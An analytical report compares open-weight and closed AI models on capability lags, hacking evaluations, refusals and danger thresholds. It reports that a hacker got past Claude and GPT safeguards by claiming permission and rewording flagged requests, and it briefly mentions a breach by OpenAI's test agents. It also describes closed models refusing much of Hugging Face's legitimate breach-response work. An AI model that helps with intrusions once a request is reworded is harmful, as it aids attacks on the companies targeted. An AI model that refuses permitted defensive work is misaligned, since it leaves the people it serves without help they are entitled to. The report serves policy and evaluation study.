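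Cloutier and colleagues also think that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose a set of benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

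The data seem too thin to show that the lag halves with each era. Three eras give only two comparisons, and half of 8.5 months is 4.25, which is close to the Kimi result but not the GLM one. The result also depends on where each era starts and which model the analysts choose as its first. The data do support the more modest claim that open developers copied the latest big advance faster than the one before.

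Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the trend and wrongly predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka found that the best open model was still 93 days behind that day. At the pessimistic end of the estimates, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

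### Why public tests flatter open models

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability. Scores are much harder to inflate in these ways if the organisation that runs the benchmark keeps the questions private.

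A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, suggests that the lag is much longer on private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

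Closed developers also train for benchmarks, so contamination can explain the difference only if open developers gain more from it. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers optimise more aggressively for public tests, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Large closed developers also have more paying customers and can learn from what those customers do, so they may focus less on published scores.

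The private figure also has problems, most of which would make the lag look too long. People who run private tests often avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use a copy of the model hosted by another company. If that company has set the model up badly, the score drops. Some private benchmarks are only partly private, and OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one of them, FrontierMath. If that raised the scores of closed models, they would appear to have reached each level earlier than they did. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the analysis relied on judgment about which records of a model first reaching a level to trust.

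Even with those problems, a lag of eight months is probably closer than four to what users notice in unfamiliar work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

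The 17-benchmark analysis also found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. This contradicts Cloutier and colleagues, and the available data aren't enough to show which is right. It would be unwise to base policy on the assumption that the lag will vanish or that it will grow.

### The lag in hacking

Hacking is the hazard with the best direct measurements. In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two open models it considered most likely to lead.

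The first part had 70 tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a software flaw, breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI has a larger suite of 96 tasks but used this subset to compare the results with earlier ones. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

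GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On these tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 took about four months to match GPT-5.3-Codex, which had triggered OpenAI's High safeguards for hacking. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 crossed the High threshold, since OpenAI's rating was precautionary and AISI wasn't testing for that threshold. But it is one of the few results that connect how far open models trail the frontier with how close they are to a danger threshold.

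The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI used several simulated networks and described one in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking.

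AISI combined the two parts into a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Full run on a simulated network | Average narrow task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
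| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts could partly make up for using a weaker model on tasks where one success is enough, but they don't help with a step the model can't do. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on them might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

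The study's main weakness as a forecast is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

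Epoch AI's later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI built from hacking tests. The top open model was GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI had tested. By October it had scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171 by then.

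Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months is compatible with AISI's earlier estimate of 4 to 7, and it doesn't show that the lag had grown, because the two were measured differently. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, and GLM-5.3, which almost matched it, was already in use by August 21, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was therefore at most four months behind GPT-5.5. Neither estimate is precise, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

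Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

### What these lags mean for state-backed models

All these estimates describe the best open models at a given date, not the models from France, South Korea, Japan, the Gulf or India. Even Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was about six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

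The gap can be much larger for a state-backed model. Abu Dhabi's Falcon-40B came out in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, and scores 103.5 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, compared with 126.0 for GPT-4. The best open models in 2026 have an average gap of 8 points, while Falcon-40B's is 22.5.

The published lags set a minimum for state-backed models. If a state-backed model scores lower than the best open model on the same test, its lag on that date is at least as long, because the first closed model to reach the lower score came out no later than the first to reach the higher one. To find out how much longer the lag is, someone has to run the model on the test, and often nobody has. Only 15 of the 110 entries in Raschka's gallery in November 2026 had a total score on version 5.0 of the AA Index, and Epoch AI gives an ECI score only to models with enough public benchmark results.

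## China: the open models that set the comparison

Most of the strongest open models of 2026 come from two Beijing companies, Z.AI (which makes the GLM models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). Government laboratories in the United States and Britain have tested models from both for hacking ability, and the results are direct evidence of how close downloadable models have come to a danger threshold.

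### Whether China counts as a state backer

Neither Z.AI nor Moonshot is a state laboratory like the one in Abu Dhabi. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.AI in 2019, and the company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion. Mehta reported in *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5* (2026) that Moonshot's backers include the technology company Alibaba and the investment firm HongShan.

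Moonshot also seems to have been short of computing power. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. This suggests that the company did not have a generous allocation of public computing.

But the Chinese state clearly approves of what these companies are doing. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Laboratories at two public universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, also submitted 537 of the 2,436 software flaws that Z.AI's public register listed in August 2026.

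South Korea and India support their models with money and chips from a named programme. A Chinese model would be state-backed in the same sense if it received public investment or subsidised computing, but government approval alone isn't enough. Chinese local governments offer AI companies both kinds of support, but CAISI's profile of Z.AI doesn't link either to GLM-5.2. Under this strict definition, GLM and Kimi are therefore private models with government approval, although under a broader one China is the world's most successful state champion of open models.

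Whether states that favour openness spread dangerous capabilities depends largely on whether China is counted among them. If it is, at least one such state has let its companies publish models close to written danger thresholds. If it isn't, the question is about much weaker models from other countries. The strict reading, which excludes China, fits the evidence on funding better. The broad reading is more useful for asking which government could have stopped a release, since Beijing could probably have stopped either company and didn't.

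In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the final rules cover downloadable weights, the state will have a direct say in which models its companies can publish. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, thinks Chinese AI rules have so far focused more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

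### How GLM-5.2 compares with American models

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers, as an attacker would. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed those models by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

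CAISI calculated these overall figures by combining many benchmarks with much the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger succeeds ten times for every failure, or about 91 percent of the time.

The individual scores (in percent) vary a lot from test to test:

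| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

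Every model is near the maximum on the tests in the first two rows, so GLM-5.2's scores there don't show that it had caught up. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. Z.AI had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's own test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

The security company Irregular reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), which places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 showed comparable technical skill on short, well-defined tasks, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, often getting through the first stage and then losing its way. The three closed models did better on those scenarios.

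The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as hacking and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, according to The Next Web. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must be incomplete, though, because Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark.

### Refusals

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten practical tasks in building attacks that didn't state a malicious purpose. The model seems to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could be used for.

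GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did and gave more detailed answers, though it blocked more questions than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, which is a fair comparison of what users get. It didn't test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals trained out, and an attacker using one would get even fewer refusals than these results suggest.

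Refusals are an imperfect defence in closed models too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions that showed little skill. He told the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each one by rewording the request. Uren thinks the same hacker could now get as much help from an open model on his own machine. The developer of that model could not cut off his access, as the closed developers could have by banning his account.

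### What the matches imply about thresholds

GLM-5.2 doesn't necessarily merit the same danger rating as a model it performs like. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, so GLM-5.2 doesn't cross one by matching Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Matching GPT-5.2 overall doesn't imply OpenAI's High rating for hacking either, because OpenAI first applied that rating two months after GPT-5.2 came out.

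GPT-5.3-Codex is the better comparison, because GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on AISI's narrow tasks. Under the precautionary standard that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have been hard to rule out a High rating for GLM-5.2 too.

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI measured whether the model answered its biology questions and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. But Anthropic switched on its precautionary biological safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI did so in July, both for models well behind GPT-5.2. If GLM-5.2 is roughly equal to GPT-5.2 overall, and SaferAI is right about its biology, Z.AI probably couldn't have ruled out that the model had reached either company's lower biological threshold.

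This comparison falls well short of showing that GLM-5.2 would help a novice make a weapon. The randomised trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit in the laboratory, and nobody has published a similar trial of GLM-5.2. Faced with the same doubt, Anthropic and OpenAI added protections, while Z.AI published the weights without a safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web.

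### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. At the launch on August 14, 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wanted to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

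GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some tasks involved finding software flaws, so Z.AI was deliberately training for part of this ability. But Z.AI writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws.

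Z.AI then published the full model, with 753 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The model card gives benchmark scores and test settings but no findings from the two weeks of safety work. It also reports no test of a copy retrained for misuse, like the test OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safety work changed anything.

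The delay gave defenders some time. Z.AI's register, compiled with the help of GLM models, listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. But on August 18, ten days before the weights were due, only 53 of the listed flaws were public and the rest were still under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Some of those may already have had fixes, but two weeks is very little time to repair that many, and anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws. noze also warns against crediting the model with the whole list, since a single security company, Clouditera, submitted 56 percent of it.

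Z.AI presents the release as a benefit to defenders, and at least one case supports this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's test agents after American models had declined to help. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in people believing that, but Axios reports that Z.AI also acknowledged it couldn't control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

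By the time the model card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, other people had posted 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

### Why GLM-5.3 leads one hacking test and trails on others

Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 beat every other model it compared on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws. On two tests of building attacks it did much worse than the American leaders:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
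|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 130 | 247 | 293 |

CyberGym measures an early step in an attack. The model gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which usually makes the program crash. It doesn't have to discover a new flaw or turn the known one into a working attack, a later and harder step that ExploitBench and ExploitGym test.

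A crash does not necessarily reveal a usable weakness. CyberGym used AI to look for new flaws and got 759 crashes. People sorted through them and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes, according to noze.

CyberGym also no longer separates the best models. All eight models in Z.AI's comparison scored between 77.2 and 84.5 percent, including GLM-5.2, which was far weaker at building attacks. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, and Z.AI ran the test once, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Scores also depend on how much information a model gets about the flaw. In the original CyberGym study, one older model's success rate rose from about 3 percent to 17 percent as it received more information. Z.AI doesn't state on its card how much GLM-5.3 received.

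Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Epoch's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks. GLM-5.3 can therefore top CyberGym and still be 6 to 7 months behind on the index. The index and the two attack-building tests are more informative than CyberGym about how close a model is to OpenAI's thresholds, because those thresholds concern attacks that succeed.

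Being behind doesn't make the model harmless, as Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment with published security fixes showed.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. The model scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of the AA Index, fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

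The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability just before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

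The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. This is closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns attacks at scale, than anything GLM-5.2 had done. K3 was still far from the Critical threshold. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

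At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. The best closed models started solving some in early 2026, and K3 became the first open model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it scored 55 on a later version of the AA Index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. He thinks no open model had come so close to the top of that index before. Its weights came out in November.

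Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's hacking improved during post-training, and it removed security-related data before the open release while keeping general coding tasks. It then compared versions trained with and without that data, using its own test in which models attack real, recently disclosed flaws. The version trained with the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

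The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so filtering the later training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls such a comparison rare but points out that outsiders can't check a result from an internal test. If the figures are roughly right, K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than the K3 that governments tested in July, and their assessment understates what the best open models can now do.

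Moonshot doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It defends K3.1 Pro by arguing that it still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard only requires open models to stay behind closed ones, so it sets no limit on how dangerous they may become. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking, had been public for three months by December 3, so Moonshot could use the same argument to publish a model that is only slightly less capable.

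Moonshot's licences don't limit dangerous use in practice, since a criminal can ignore them. They mainly protect the company's revenue. In the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, Moonshot asked large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter. Willison explains that a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. A government that wanted a large national cloud company to sell access to K3 would therefore need Moonshot's consent, which brings back some of the dependence on a foreign supplier that open weights were supposed to remove. K3.1 Pro has its own custom licence.

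## France: Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is the best AI model from outside the United States and China in independent tests, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). The Paris company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on October 29, 2026, and promotes the model heavily for finding and repairing software flaws. It is therefore the most likely of the state-backed models from outside China to have come near a danger threshold in hacking.

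### Ties to the French state

The French state supports Mistral as an investor and a customer. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns a share of Mistral, but so do many private investors. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with Samsung among the investors, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models.

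Mistral doesn't seem to have relied on public computing for Large 4. It trained the model on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, called this "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

Stock says customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask most often for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks.

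The French state has no obvious way to stop a release through its ties to Mistral. It could object as a shareholder or threaten to move its contracts to another company, but the binding safety rules for Large 4 come from the European Union.

### From Large 3 to Large 4

Mistral published three important open models in eleven months. Large 3 came out on December 2, 2025, and Medium 3.5 on April 28, 2026, according to Mistral's *Changelog*. Large 4 followed in October.

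Large 3 and Large 4 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), named after Mistral's nickname for Large 4, reports that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 4 of its 128 "experts" plus a shared one for each token. That makes 49 billion active parameters, or 52 billion with the layers that read and write tokens, which is why published figures differ.

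The published scores give at best a minimum for each model's frontier lag.

| Model | Closest comparison on one test | What it implies about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | Sixth among open models on LMArena | At least as long as the best open model's |
| Medium 3.5 | No scores in Mistral's changelog | Unknown |
| Large 4 | 26 on version 5.0.1 of the AA Index, where the best downloadable models had about 32 | Longer than that of the best open models |

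LMArena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. According to Mistral, five open models ranked above Large 3 there when it launched. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that the best open models trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months. Large 3 was probably further behind than that, although Epoch AI's estimate used other tests.

Mistral's changelog calls Medium 3.5 "frontier-class" without any figures. The label can't be turned into a lag.

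More people have tested Large 4. The preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the AA Index and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the same score, but it is a weaker member of the GPT-6 family, and other closed models had almost certainly reached 38 before it. The lag is therefore longer than the time between Luna's release and Large 4's.

Version 5.0 of the index came out two days before Large 4's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each scored 32, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. Large 4's score of 26 is 6 points below that week's best models with published weights and 32 below Opus 5.5, assuming the small revision to version 5.0.1 didn't change the scores much.

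On the older version, Large 4's preview was one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's update explains part of the change. But 60 percent of the new version comes from tests with private questions or answers, and open models as a group did worse on it, so Large 4's earlier score may have overstated its ability.

### Three weeks between the preview and the weights

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6. Customers could use the model only through Mistral's own service, where the company could filter requests and watch for abuse. Mistral said that security companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" were testing the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", but it didn't name the states.

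According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral planned to publish the weights on October 27. It published them two days later. The total delay was a week longer than Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, but Mistral used the time to finish training as well as to test, so it's hard to know how much of the delay was for safety.

The extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns to favour the approaches that work. It raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral also added settings for how long the model thinks and a compressed version that runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A small company or a criminal group with some money could rent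 four of these chips.

Mistral kept training the model during the test period. The outside testers began with a version that was much worse at coding than the published one, so tasks it failed in early October may have been possible for it by the end of the month. Somewhat reassuringly, the model hardly changed on the two hacking measures that Mistral reported for both versions.

| Measure | Preview | Released model | Other open models |
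|---|---|---|---|
| AA Cyber Index | 50% | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, GLM-5.3 Flash 50%, Kimi K3 41%, GLM-5.3 36% |
| CyberGym-E2E | 82% | 79% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 79%, GLM-5.3 Flash 74%, GLM-5.3 29% |
| Refusal of malicious hacking requests | 95% | 96.6% | Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma 4 31B 84%, DeepSeek V4-Pro 51% |

The AA Cyber Index, which includes the CyberGym-E2E test, measures how well a model finds flaws in a codebase, reproduces them and repairs them without breaking anything else. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding", but Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scoring higher on the index.

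The preview also solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Unlike the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, none of these tests measures the later stages of an attack, such as turning a flaw into a working exploit or moving through a company's network.

Mistral Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 percent of the hacking-related prompts in three public sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. That is the highest rate Mistral measured for any open model, though about one malicious request in 29 still gets through. Maier points out that none of Mistral's figures measures what happens after someone trains the refusals away. Mistral doesn't appear to have published a test of a retrained copy, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b.

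Maier also notes that Mistral saw some misuse for hacking in the preview's live traffic and was adjusting its safeguards. This is evidence that people with bad intentions try such a model within weeks.

Mistral quotes security companies that tried the model. One of them, the American consultancy Booz Allen, found that Large 4 detected as many flaws in source code as other leading models, at an attractive cost. This is evidence about the model's value to defenders, but Mistral has said much less about what its testers managed to do with the model when they acted as attackers.

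### Why a refusal says nothing about ability

Mistral's boldest claim, made in the preview announcement, is that Large 4 scored 82 percent on CyberGym-E2E, "the highest of any model". The benchmark requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Mistral explained in the same passage that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task.

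A model's score on such a test is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. A model that attempts 2 tasks out of 100 and solves both scores 2 percent, as does a model that attempts all 100 and solves 2. But the first model might have been able to solve the other 98, so a near-zero score caused by refusals doesn't show how skilled a model is.

Large 4 beat Astra and Opus 5.5 on CyberGym-E2E only because the two closed models refused the tasks. Tests they did attempt show that they are far more capable than Large 4. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, and in October Astra and Opus 5.5 tied for first on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

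Refusals may also distort the comparison between open models. GLM-5.3 scored 29 percent on CyberGym-E2E, while its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 74 percent. A smaller version is rarely 45 points more capable than the full model, and Z.AI had reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 on the original CyberGym, which only requires a model to trigger a known flaw. GLM-5.3's low score therefore seems more likely to come from refusals or a fault in the test setup than from a lack of ability. Because the AA Cyber Index includes CyberGym-E2E, that score may also inflate Large 4's 15-point lead over GLM-5.3 on the index.

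The comparison does show what an ordinary user could get on October 6. Opus 5.5 and Astra would probably have refused a request to reproduce a flaw, while Large 4 would usually have done the work. Mistral argues that defenders need a model that will do this, because a company often has to prove that a flaw is real before it can fix it. In July, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work that Hugging Face's staff needed done to respond to the breach by OpenAI's test agents.

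Like a defender, an attacker has to reproduce a flaw before exploiting it, and may word the request in exactly the same way. Large 4 can refuse 96.6 percent of malicious requests and still score 79 percent on CyberGym-E2E because the refusal tests mostly use openly harmful prompts, while the benchmark tasks look like ordinary security work. An attacker who doesn't state a motive will probably get the same help as a defender.

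Closed developers handle this by vetting users, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's advanced hacking work to approved testers. Large 4's weights, however, are available to everyone. Still, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash all scored within five points of the released Large 4 on the same test, so it added little to what other open models could already do there.

### Weaker results in programming

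Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that Artificial Analysis's revised tests show gaps in the model's programming ability, though they support the company's claims about cyber defence.

The size of the revision shows up in Mistral's own announcements. In October the company reported a score of 49.8 percent for the preview on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. This was the plain average of three tests that Artificial Analysis had run privately, before the public launch of its testing software:

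(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) / 3 = 49.8

The last of the three is Terminal-Bench, on which the released model later reached 41 percent. If the other two scores had stayed the same, the average would have risen to 54. But Mistral reports an index score of 48 for the released model. If Artificial Analysis still averages the same three tests, the average of the other two must have fallen from about 60.5 to about 51.5. The final version of the testing software probably gave the model lower scores than the private version did, although the extra training could also have made Large 4 worse at those tasks.

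Large 4's score of 48 still puts it roughly level with GLM-5.3, and it used 47 percent fewer tokens per task, which helps reduce computing costs. That is a real achievement for a company with a small cluster, but the evidence does not support calling it the best open model for coding.

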